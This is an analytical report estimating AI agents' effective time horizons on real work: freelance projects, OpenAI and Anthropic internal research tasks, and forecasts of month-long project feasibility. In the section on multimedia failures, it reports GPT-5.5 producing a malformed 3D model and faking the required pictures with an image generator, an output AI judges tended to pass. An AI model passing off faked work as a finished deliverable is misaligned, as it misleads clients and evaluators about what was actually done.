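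Results from actual use were even worse at the time. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR took the requests for its study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from that trial, and thinks the work left after the tests pass could partly explain why the developers were slower despite those scores.

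## How much of the failure on freelance projects the horizon explains

Freelance projects are long, and agents are unreliable on long tasks, so agents would fail some of the projects in the Remote Labor Index even if every one were a tidy programming job. We can estimate how many by using a model's success curve on METR's tasks to predict what share of the freelance projects the model should complete, then comparing that prediction with its actual score. This calculation is this report's own, not METR's or the Center for AI Safety's.

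### Predicting GPT-5's score

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The ratio between them gives its curve a slope $\beta$ of about 0.815. Mazeika and colleagues give the median project length as 11.5 hours, or 690 minutes, which is five times GPT-5's 50% horizon. The predicted success rate on a project of that length is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (690/137)^{0.815}} \approx 0.21$$

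GPT-5 should therefore have completed about 50 of the 240 projects. It completed four, or 1.67%.

The prediction is still wrong under other reasonable assumptions. Project lengths are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and go up to 450 hours. Averaging over that distribution raises the prediction to 26%, while using the mean length of 28.9 hours lowers it to 11%. METR later raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which would make the prediction 28%.

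Errors in the human times can't explain the result either. Freelancers reported their own hours, often in round numbers, and only 84% of projects have a reported time. But for METR's curve to predict a score of 1.67%, the median project would have to take about 340 hours, 30 times as long as reported. Brand and Burnham also note that the reported hours agree well with what clients paid.

Length and reliability still seem to account for many of GPT-5's failures, since the curve predicts that it would fail 79% of projects and it failed 98%. They account for fewer of the failures in stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which the curve predicts would fail only about half of the projects.

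### Effective horizons

The same formula can be solved for the horizon that would produce a given score. For GPT-5, this effective horizon is

$$h = \frac{690}{(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}} = \frac{690}{59^{1/0.815}} \approx 4.6 \text{ minutes}$$

That is about 30 times shorter than its horizon on METR's tasks.

Newer models have beaten the leaderboard's top score of 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, reports that the model scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The table repeats the calculation for several models, using GPT-5's slope and the median project length for each.

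| Model | 50% horizon on METR's tasks | Predicted success | Actual success | Effective horizon | Times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 21% | 1.67% | 5 min | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 h | 34% | 3.75% | 13 min | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 51% | 4.17% | 15 min | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | no figure | no figure | 15.8% | 1 h 29 min | no figure |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | up to 27 h | 67% | 41.3% | 7 h 30 min | about 4 |

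The last row is the least certain. The 27 hours is METR's figure for the best public models in November, which may not include Fable 5.2, and it comes from the newer set of tasks.

The effective horizon grew 19-fold between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, doubling every 2.4 months. The rate is almost the same if the comparison extends to Fable 5.2. But GPT-5 wasn't the best agent on the index in 2025, and measured from Manus's 2.5%, the growth to Fable 5 was about 12-fold. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time on METR's tasks at 3.6 months, so the horizon on freelance work appears to be catching up with the horizon on those tasks.

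The growth was very uneven, though. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the effective horizon tripled while the horizon on METR's tasks grew fivefold, so the gap widened. The effective horizon then grew sixfold in the four months to Fable 5, but some of that growth came from changes to the set-up, as the index's testers also gave agents larger budgets and a critic to review their drafts. It then roughly quadrupled between Fable 5.1, which scores 17.9%, and Fable 5.2. Without Fable 5.2, the longest effective horizon in November would be about 2 hours 20 minutes.

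The starting point is also uncertain because it depends on four successes. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's success rate is about 0.5% to 4.2%, which implies an effective horizon of 1 to 15 minutes. Even 15 minutes is a ninth of its horizon on METR's tasks.

The next table shows how the results change with the slope and with the choice of project length.

| Assumption | GPT-5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 | Doubling time, GPT-5 to Fable 5 |
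|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length, slope 0.815 | 5 min | 1 h 29 min | 7.5 h | 2.4 months |
| Median length, slope 0.6 | 46 sec | 43 min | 6.4 h | 1.7 months |
| Median length, slope 1 | 12 min | 2 h 10 min | 8.1 h | 2.9 months |
| Mean length, slope 0.815 | 12 min | 3 h 43 min | 19 h | 2.4 months |
| Full spread of lengths, slope 0.815 | 2 min | 57 min | 6.7 h | 2.2 months |

Using the mean instead of the median makes every effective horizon 2.5 times as long but doesn't change the growth rate. The slope matters most for GPT-5 because its score of 1.67% is so far from 50% that a flatter curve has to be extended much further to reach it.

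Averaging over the full spread of lengths is closest to what METR does for other benchmarks when it has only an overall score. METR assumes a typical slope and finds the horizon at which the average predicted success matches the real score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave estimates within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. But METR warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, and GPT-5's effective horizon is about 1/150 as long as the median project.

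### When longer projects aren't harder

A more serious problem is that the success curve assumes agents fail more often as projects get longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long they took a professional, it found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. It concludes that horizon analysis doesn't work on the index and continues to report the automation rate instead.

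METR would probably exclude the index too under its own rules. It leaves out a benchmark if doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. It also cautions that an effective horizon may be less informative than a percentage score when task length predicts success poorly.

Fable 5.2's effective horizon of 7.5 hours is therefore only its score converted into hours. It doesn't mean that the model completes most three-hour projects and fails most 30-hour ones. The calculated doubling times have the same weakness, since a flatter slope makes growth look faster, and the formula gives no answer when the slope is zero.

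The odds of success let us compare progress on the index and on METR's tasks without relying on project length. On the index, they rose from one success for every 59 failures with GPT-5 to one for every 1.4 with Fable 5.2, about a 40-fold increase in 15 months. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the slope stays at GPT-5's value, the odds on a METR task of fixed length rise about tenfold in that time. So agents still appear to have improved faster on the index than on METR's tasks, though the same doubts about the set-up and about relying on one model apply.

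The flat pattern also weakens the idea that length explains most of GPT-5's failures. If the log-normal description is right, about 24 of the projects take a professional less than two hours. GPT-5 should have had better than even odds on each of those and completed at least 12. It completed only four projects of any length. Those four were worth $1,180 in total, an average of $295, while the median project cost $200, so they weren't all tiny jobs. GPT-5 would probably have failed many of the long projects even if they had been short.

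One reason is that hours partly measure how laborious a project is. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects and concluded that multimedia work has many fiddly details that take people time. Modelling and animating a set of earbuds took 60 hours, and arranging *Singing in the Rain* for a particular list of instruments took 30. The Center for AI Safety gives digital art and coding as examples of work that can take a person hours but a model minutes, while transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game are quick for a professional but still out of reach for agents.

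METR found something similar with questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. Length makes a task harder when it adds steps that can go wrong, and METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps of reasoning because the question itself gets no bigger.

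The index's flat line could also come from combining all the trades. Longer projects might still be harder within each trade, but the trades that agents are good at might happen to have longer projects. The Center's chart groups projects only by length, so it can't rule this out. If this is the explanation, a separate horizon for each trade could still be useful.

A task's length may be a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed, even within programming. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of real freelance software jobs and the prices clients paid. METR reports that the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to a job's price range. This surprised METR because the benchmark seems to need much the same skills as METR's own tasks. In the January 2026 note on the horizon's limits, a METR researcher wrote that price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours,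 and still could not explain the result.

The SWE-Lancer result covers one old model and uses prices instead of measured times, and a price can also reflect urgency or a generous client. But on the Remote Labor Index, price and hours are closely related, with a correlation of 0.785 between their logarithms. The SWE-Lancer result is therefore a reason to think METR's success curve may not apply to freelance work, even when the work is programming.

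### How much the kind of work matters

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks to find out whether its software trend was unusual. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. On tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind.

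That gap is larger than the 30-fold gap for GPT-5, so weak computer use alone could have produced GPT-5's score. METR's estimate for computer use is rough, because METR had no results for individual tasks and had to assume a slope. Part of the difficulty with computer use was very basic. On OSWorld, one of the benchmarks in the comparison, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its developers examined.

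Other domains differ even more. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than the rest. In a January note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. By contrast, Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that computers of the early 1990s would have had a horizon of hours or days if it were measured on chess.

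Computer use has improved a lot since then. OSWorld's tasks take people a median of about 112 seconds, and in 2025 people completed about 73% of them while the best systems completed a little over 40%. Anthropic now reports a score of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on part of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but simple computer tasks are no longer a major obstacle for the best models.

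Computer-use skills don't explain the current differences on the index either. Opus 5.5 scores almost 8 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.1, but only half a point higher on the index. Fable 5.2 scores just 2 points higher than Opus 5.5 on OSWorld 2.1, but almost twice as high on the index. Operating software is clearly a small part of designing a product, though three models are too few to prove much.

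Most of the index is video, 3D, design and audio work, which METR doesn't test. Music composition makes up about 6% of the projects, according to Mazeika and colleagues. Brand and Burnham say the index emphasizes multimedia because evaluators had to be able to judge the results by looking at them or listening to them.

Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. The index therefore understates what agents can do in freelance work overall. Suppose writing made up a fifth of the projects and GPT-5 could complete 80% of them. GPT-5's overall score would then be 17% instead of 1.67%, close to what METR's curve predicts.

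Readers can use Brand and Burnham's review to compare the index with two other benchmarks of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and its tasks are mostly research and writing. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| Benchmark | Average human time | Who judges the work | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
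| Remote Labor Index | 29 h | People, against a professional's version | 4% |
| GDPval | 7 h | People, against a professional's version | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 h | An AI, against a list of criteria | 30% |

APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the benchmarks but is not the easiest. It uses tasks designed to be hard for models and fills the agent's computer with irrelevant files. These choices probably affect the results more than the tasks' two-hour length does.

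GDPval is the most revealing comparison because people judge the results in a similar way on both benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval's tasks but only 2.5% of the index's projects. Using the average task length for each, the formula gives it an effective horizon of about 21 hours on GDPval and 19 minutes on the index. Since both benchmarks use human judging, that can't be the main cause of the 65-fold difference.

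The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.2 ran at a higher effort setting on GDPval, experts wrote those tasks specially for the benchmark, and preferring one document to another may be a lower standard than accepting a finished product. But the kind of work is the most obvious remaining difference, and probably the largest cause of the low scores on the index in 2025 and early 2026.

### What goes wrong on multimedia projects

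The failures fit this explanation. Besides the poor quality and missing files that Scale Labs reports, 15% of the agents' submissions had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one 3D view to the next. Agents also delivered 8-second videos when the client wanted 8 minutes. Their successes in 2025 included separating vocals from music, making advertisements with an image generator, and writing code for interactive charts. A model could do most of this work in text or with a single specialised tool.

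Mazeika and colleagues say many failures happen because agents can't check their work and fix their mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result or interacting with it. A coding agent can run the tests and read the error message, but an agent that has made a 3D ring has to look at it and notice that the prongs are crude.

The Center for AI Safety found the same weakness when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent. It adjusted the AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge passed more than twice as many projects as people did: 17.9% versus 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.33% for Opus 4.8.

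In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. It made a malformed, untextured model and faked the picture with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to catch this. The Center says AI judges struggle to do so because they lack the same software skills that the AI workers lack, which would also limit how much an AI critic can improve an agent's drafts.

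The early test conditions also contributed to the failures. Brand and Burnham note that agents originally had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop the agents used, so they had to work with less capable alternatives. The average attempt cost $2.34 of the $30 allowed, so money wasn't the constraint.

Even with more time and more software, Opus 4.5 scored under 4%. GPT-5 completed two projects with a full desktop and four with only a command line, so access to visual software apparently didn't help it, although the numbers are tiny.

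Fable 5.2's much higher score suggests that these skills can improve quickly. Anthropic calls it its best model for 3D, hardware and motion design, and says it can create animations and educational videos with sound by writing code. Working in code would let a model avoid some of the visual software that agents handle badly. This explanation also fits the jump from 17.9% to 41.3% in a single release better than a general increase in horizon does, since the same change in the odds would take about seven and a half months on METR's trend.

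### Projects are still easier than jobs

Even these projects are more self-contained than jobs, as Brand and Burnham argued in February 2026. The agent gets all the information it needs at the start and submits its work once, while employees have to find the relevant files among many others and follow their company's policies and strategy.

Brand and Burnham think this tidiness is less of a distortion for freelance work, because freelancers do start with little context. They expect agents that score highly to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

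Epoch AI has since tested agents on tasks its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use the same kinds of tools as employees, and Epoch AI held them to the standards it expects of human work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

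A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the one that completes 41.3% of the index's projects. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

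## Success rates on real work inside AI companies

AI companies can study real work on a much larger scale because their researchers hand tasks to agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November 18, examines how coding agents are changing the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed a task without human help.

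| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months but are still far below what you would expect from METR's results. On a typical success curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 88% of tasks in the shorter band and 80% in the longer one.

OpenAI's researchers mostly work on software and machine learning, the same fields METR tests. Trouble with video and 3D design accounts for many of the failures on the Remote Labor Index, but it can't explain this gap.

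### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post with the same main title, describes an earlier version of the method. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

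These figures are less reliable than METR's, because OpenAI relies on an AI's judgement of what happened and on estimated times. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could also skew the results. If those made up a fifth of the tasks in the shorter band in October, the true success rate could be anywhere between 37% and 57%.

But success without any human help is a strict standard. According to the September post, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. The success rate including those tasks was therefore more than twice the rate without them.

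Some of the agents that got help might have succeeded without it. A researcher watching an agent work may step in to save ten minutes, or because they have changed their mind about what they want, whereas nobody steps in when an agent is working on METR's tasks.

### From two length bands to a horizon

METR's success curve can be used to convert OpenAI's success rates into a task horizon. OpenAI did not make this calculation, which uses only two data points for each month.

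The curve works in ratios, so the natural middle of each band is its geometric mean, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one. The tasks in one band are then twice as long as those in the other, and the slope is

$$\beta = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{odds of success at 2 to 4 hours}}{\text{odds of success at 4 to 8 hours}}\right)$$

In March the odds were 0.30 and 0.15, so $\beta$ was 1.0. In October they were 0.85 and 0.54, so $\beta$ was 0.66. The October horizons are

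$$h = 2.83 \times 0.852^{1/0.66} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}, \qquad t_{80} = \frac{2.2}{4^{1/0.66}} \approx 0.27 \text{ hours}$$

The same steps for March give a 50% horizon of 0.8 hours and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. Over the next seven months, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, but the 80% horizon rose only to 16 minutes. Taken at face value, these figures mean that agents are getting much better at sometimes completing long tasks but hardly any better at working reliably.

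A good reason not to take it at face value is that both 80% horizons lie far outside the data, since the shortest task in either band takes two hours. A small change in one success rate can therefore move them a long way, and worse results can even produce a longer horizon. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the calculated 80% horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 16.

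METR had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 and found that giving all models the same slope predicted results better. The next table applies the same method to OpenAI's data, using the average of the two monthly slopes.

| Slope | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each month (1.0 and 0.66) | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 13 min | 16 min |
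| Same for both months (0.83) | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 7 min | 28 min |

With a shared slope, both horizons quadruple, doubling about every 3.5 months. With separate slopes, the 50% horizon doubles every 5 months and the 80% horizon every 19. Two bands aren't enough to tell which version is right. That would require knowing how often agents succeed on delegated tasks that take people 10 to 30 minutes.

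Measured by the odds of success, agents improved on OpenAI's real work about as fast as they did on METR's tasks. Between March and October, the odds rose 2.9-fold in the shorter band and 3.6-fold in the longer one. METR's trend implies a rise of about 3.2-fold for a task of fixed length over the same period, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the slope is typical. Comparing odds avoids having to extend the curve to short tasks.

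In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending the October curves to a task of three working days gives a success rate of 13% to 17% without help. OpenAI's claim may still be true, but only because its definition includes human direction.

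### What researchers choose to delegate

Success rates vary widely by type of task. EconoTimes reports that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the inference and serving tasks as complex coding tasks.

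If monitoring and inference-code tasks were equally long, agents' time horizon for monitoring would be about 16 times their horizon for inference code. On METR's trend, horizons take more than a year to grow that much. The monitoring tasks may be shorter, but differences in the work could also plausibly explain the gap. Monitoring mostly means comparing graphs and logs with what normally happens, while inference code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on expensive chips.

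OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better choices of task could explain some of the improvement since March. For example, suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, and agents never improved at either. If monitoring went from none of the delegated work to 39% of it, the overall success rate would still rise from 25% to 46%.

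There is some evidence for this worry. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, monitoring runs was among the categories that grew most notably between January and August. If it also grew within the 2-to-4-hour band, part of the increase there came from giving agents more of the work they are good at.

Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI wrote in its September post that delegating higher-level and longer tasks became more common over the year. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found a similar change among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

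Comparing tasks of the same estimated length controls for tasks getting longer, but not for tasks getting harder. Nobody knows whether the overall bias is upward or downward, so the match with METR's growth rate could be partly coincidence.

Agents would probably succeed less often on a random sample of everything OpenAI's researchers do than on the work they are given. Researchers presumably don't delegate much work that they expect an agent to ruin, and high-level planning remains a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produce. The researchers interviewed for the November report also criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

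Agents that often fail can still be useful to the people who work with them. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer makes sense if agents' work is quick to check, because even a 46% success rate would then save a lot of effort.

### Naam's case against the horizon charts

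Ramez Naam uses these data to argue against the best-known charts of AI progress. Naam compares 80% horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with the horizons that METR's trend implies for the same models. The horizon implied by METR's trend is 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

Naam makes the same comparison with AI 2027, an influential 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. By this comparison, the scenario's forecast is 111 times too high for OpenAI and 114 times too high for Google. Naam also argues that both of OpenAI's gaps grew between June and October.

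Naam blames mechanical scoring for the gap, but credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to improve its tests.

Naam also compares the labs with the frontier instead of with their own models, putting the frontier horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate is close to the 13 to 16 minutes calculated from OpenAI's two length bands with separate slopes.

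The figure for Google comes from data the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts of the work are becoming automated with humans still involved. This fits Naam's picture of agents that need a lot of help, but it would also fit a horizon much longer than 9 minutes, because a shortage of computing power or good ideas can slow research even when agents handle most of the routine tasks.

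### Replacing the reconstructed horizons

Naam's METR figures are estimates, not METR's own measurements. They are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The method uses the past relationship between ECI scores and METR's horizons to predict a new model's horizon from its score. This provides estimates for models that METR hasn't tested, but it is weakest for the newest models, because METR has few reliable horizons at that level to calibrate it. The first objection Naam lists is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure.

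METR's results suggest that Naam's 26.7-hour horizon is about five times too long. Naam used that figure in a comparison at 80% success, almost three months before METR published its own. Kinniment and colleagues report a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success, which corresponds to about 5.4 hours at 80%, assuming a typical slope. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore too high by at least the same factor.

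The smaller ratios are more robust. If Naam used the same internal horizons for them, the models' reconstructed 80% horizons were between 6 and 7 hours. Replacing those with 5.4 hours lowers the ratios from 33 to 27 for OpenAI and from 41 to 36 for Google. If the best models have a success curve as flat as METR's corrected one for Opus 4.6, their 80% horizon is 2.7 hours and the ratios fall to 13 for OpenAI and 18 for Google, which are still very large gaps.

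It is much less clear that the gap is growing. The next table compares OpenAI's March and October results with METR's horizons from around the same times, for Opus 4.6 and for the best public models in November.

| Horizon | METR, February | OpenAI, March | Ratio | METR, November | OpenAI, October | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 12 h | 51 min | 14 | 27 h | 2 h 13 min | 12 |
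| 80%, separate slopes | 1 h 10 min | 13 min | 6 | about 5.4 h | 16 min | 20 |
| 80%, shared slope | 1 h 36 min | 7 min | 14 | about 5.4 h | 28 min | 11 |

The gap grows in only one of the three rows, and that row relies on extrapolating two different slopes to tasks much shorter than any in the data. At 50% success, which requires little extrapolation, the gap stays about the same.

The comparison is rough. METR changed its tasks between the two dates, and the models it tested were not necessarily the ones OpenAI's researchers were using. Naam also starts in June instead of March, so growth could have slowed over the summer without the comparison showing it.

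Like the penalty for messiness, a gap that stays the same size only causes a delay. Todd, whose ECI-based extrapolation Naam criticises, also takes this view. If the gap stays at 12-fold, real work at OpenAI lags METR's tasks by about 13 months. If it stays at 33-fold, the lag is 18 months. In either case, Naam would be right that the charts overstate what agents can do now, but wrong that they are a poor guide to how fast agents are improving. If the 80% horizon really is stuck near 15 minutes, the charts are misleading about both.

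### Impossible tasks and other objections

Another objection on Naam's list is that some of the tasks were impossible. METR tries to remove tasks with broken instructions or scoring, but researchers don't screen their requests this way. They may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it has no permission to change, or to get good results from an idea that doesn't work.

Even a few impossible tasks would greatly lower the 80% horizon. If more than a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could never reach 80% success, so it would have no 80% horizon. If exactly a fifth were impossible in both months, fitting the curve only to the remaining tasks, with separate slopes, would give an October 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16. The horizon would then have more than doubled from 19 minutes in March, and the apparent standstill would disappear. METR's 5.4 hours would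 be about 7 times as long as the October horizon.

The figure of a fifth is only an illustration. Agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks, so few of those can be impossible, but the share of impossible tasks could be higher for open-ended requests. The 46% success rate is hard to judge without knowing how often OpenAI's own researchers complete such tasks in the estimated time. Kwa and colleagues found that even METR's skilled contractors often failed at well-specified tasks.

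Errors in the estimated times could also flatten OpenAI's success curve, as they do METR's, and make the 80% horizon too short.

The OpenAI and METR figures may also differ because they measure different people's time. METR counts the hours a contractor new to the project would need, while OpenAI may be estimating the time of its own researchers, who know the code and would finish sooner. In a small METR test, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, OpenAI's October horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would equal 11 to 40 hours of contractor time, a range that includes METR's figure of 27 hours.

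That would explain the whole gap at 50% success, but it is the most favourable reading. If unfamiliarity instead adds a fixed hour or so to each job, OpenAI's horizon would be under four hours of contractor time, and METR's would still be seven or eight times as long. Stricter judging could explain part of the remaining gap, since the horizon was about a third as long under maintainers' reviews as under tests.

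Naam also lists the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other labs. This could explain why the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare work at OpenAI and Google with the best model from any company, are about four times as high as the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each lab with its own models. A fourfold lead is two doublings, or about seven months at the current rate. But Anthropic's lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41 themselves. The lead would matter more if Anthropic's agents succeeded at real research tasks much more often, and Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data detailed enough to tell.

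### Anthropic's share-of-work figure

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

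OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, so Anthropic's shouldn't be read as a worse result. An agent with a 46% success rate would complete less than 5% of all the work if researchers delegated a tenth of it, and 37% if they delegated four fifths.

Anthropic's standard is also looser in one respect, because Claude can lead a task that a person supervises and corrects. OpenAI's measure counts a task only if the agent succeeds without intervention. The Rundown AI describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

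The speed of the rise also doesn't show how fast Claude's horizon grew. The share of work hours that Claude led rose from 1% to 26% in six months, about a 35-fold increase in the odds that it led a given hour. On METR's trend, the odds of success on a fixed task would rise less than threefold in that time. Most of the increase therefore probably came from staff reorganising their work around agents, or from tasks crossing the threshold at which Claude counts as leading rather than helping. Claude's ratings may also be too generous, as the AI judge's were on the Remote Labor Index.

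METR came closer to measuring the effect on research when it assessed Anthropic in the autumn. According to The Rundown AI, it found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. But agents that fail half of their tasks when left alone could still help produce a speed-up of that size, because Anthropic's researchers can step in.

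## When the trends make realistic projects feasible

If horizons keep doubling, agents will eventually make up any fixed gap between METR's tasks and real work, and a little arithmetic shows how long that takes. Suppose a project needs a horizon of $L$ hours, agents have a horizon of $h$ hours on METR's tasks, and that horizon doubles every $D$ months. The penalty $P$ is how many times shorter their horizon is on the work in question. The wait in months is then

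$$\text{wait} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{L \times P}{h}\right)$$

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of full-time work, or 167 hours, as their milestone. METR's November 2026 figure for the best public models is 27 hours. With no penalty, the horizon has to grow 6.2-fold, which is 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6.2). That takes a little over nine months at METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, and about 18 months at the older doubling time of seven months.

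Those waits are for agents that succeed half the time on tidy tasks that a program can score. The next table adds a penalty of 5 for requiring 80% success, 14 for real work at OpenAI (as of March 2026), and 30 for freelance projects (based on GPT-5's results in 2025). The dates are counted from METR's report of November 20, 2026.

| Work and success rate | Penalty | 40-hour project, doubling every 3.6 months | 40-hour project, every 7 months | 167-hour project, every 3.6 months | 167-hour project, every 7 months |
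|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% | none | January 2027 | March 2027 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 80% | 5 | October 2027 | July 2028 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| Work at OpenAI, 50% | 14 | March 2028 | June 2029 | October 2028 | August 2030 |
| Freelance projects, 50% | 30 | July 2028 | January 2030 | February 2029 | April 2031 |
| Work at OpenAI, 80% | 70 | November 2028 | October 2030 | July 2029 | December 2031 |

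Doubling a penalty adds only 3.6 months at the current growth rate, whereas the slower rate delays month-long projects by 9 to 30 months. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would move the dates by about four months at the current rate and eight at the slower one.

The penalty of 70 in the last row is 5 times 14. Multiplying them is reasonable because the 14 comes from comparing horizons at 50% success, so it doesn't already include the drop in horizon from requiring greater reliability. The 70 also roughly matches OpenAI's data, in which the 80% horizon in October was 58 to 101 times shorter than METR's 27 hours.

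Multiplying 14 by 30 would be a mistake because it would count the same difficulties twice. Work at OpenAI and freelance projects are both messier than METR's tasks, and a simple test can't decide whether either is good enough. The smaller penalties for messiness, missing context and review by maintainers overlap with the 14 in the same way. Multiplying 5, 14 and 30 gives 2,100, which would delay month-long projects until the end of 2030 even at the faster rate, about a year and a half later than the date in the last row.

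The penalty of 30 is also out of date for the best model. Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index implies a penalty of about 4, so the freelance row is probably too pessimistic.

### If the gap keeps growing

The table assumes that each penalty stays the same size. If the penalty itself doubles every $G$ months, the horizon on real work takes longer to double:

$$D_{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{1/D - 1/G}$$

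The next table applies this to month-long projects, starting from a penalty of 14 and METR's current doubling time.

| Penalty doubles every | Horizon on real work doubles every | 50% success on a 167-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| never | 3.6 months | October 2028 |
| 12 months | 5.1 months | August 2029 |
| 7.2 months | 7.2 months | September 2030 |
| 4 months | 36 months | 2046 |

If the gap grows slowly, it delays the point when agents can complete month-long projects by less than a year. If it grows almost as fast as the horizon, that point is decades away, and if it grows just as fast, agents never reach it.

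Naam, who argues that the gap is already widening, expects progress on real work to be much slower than the popular forecasts imply.

OpenAI's four success rates from March and October are compatible with either view. The 80% horizon would reach 167 hours in the spring of 2029 if the success curve had the same slope in both months, but not until 2041 if each month had its own slope.

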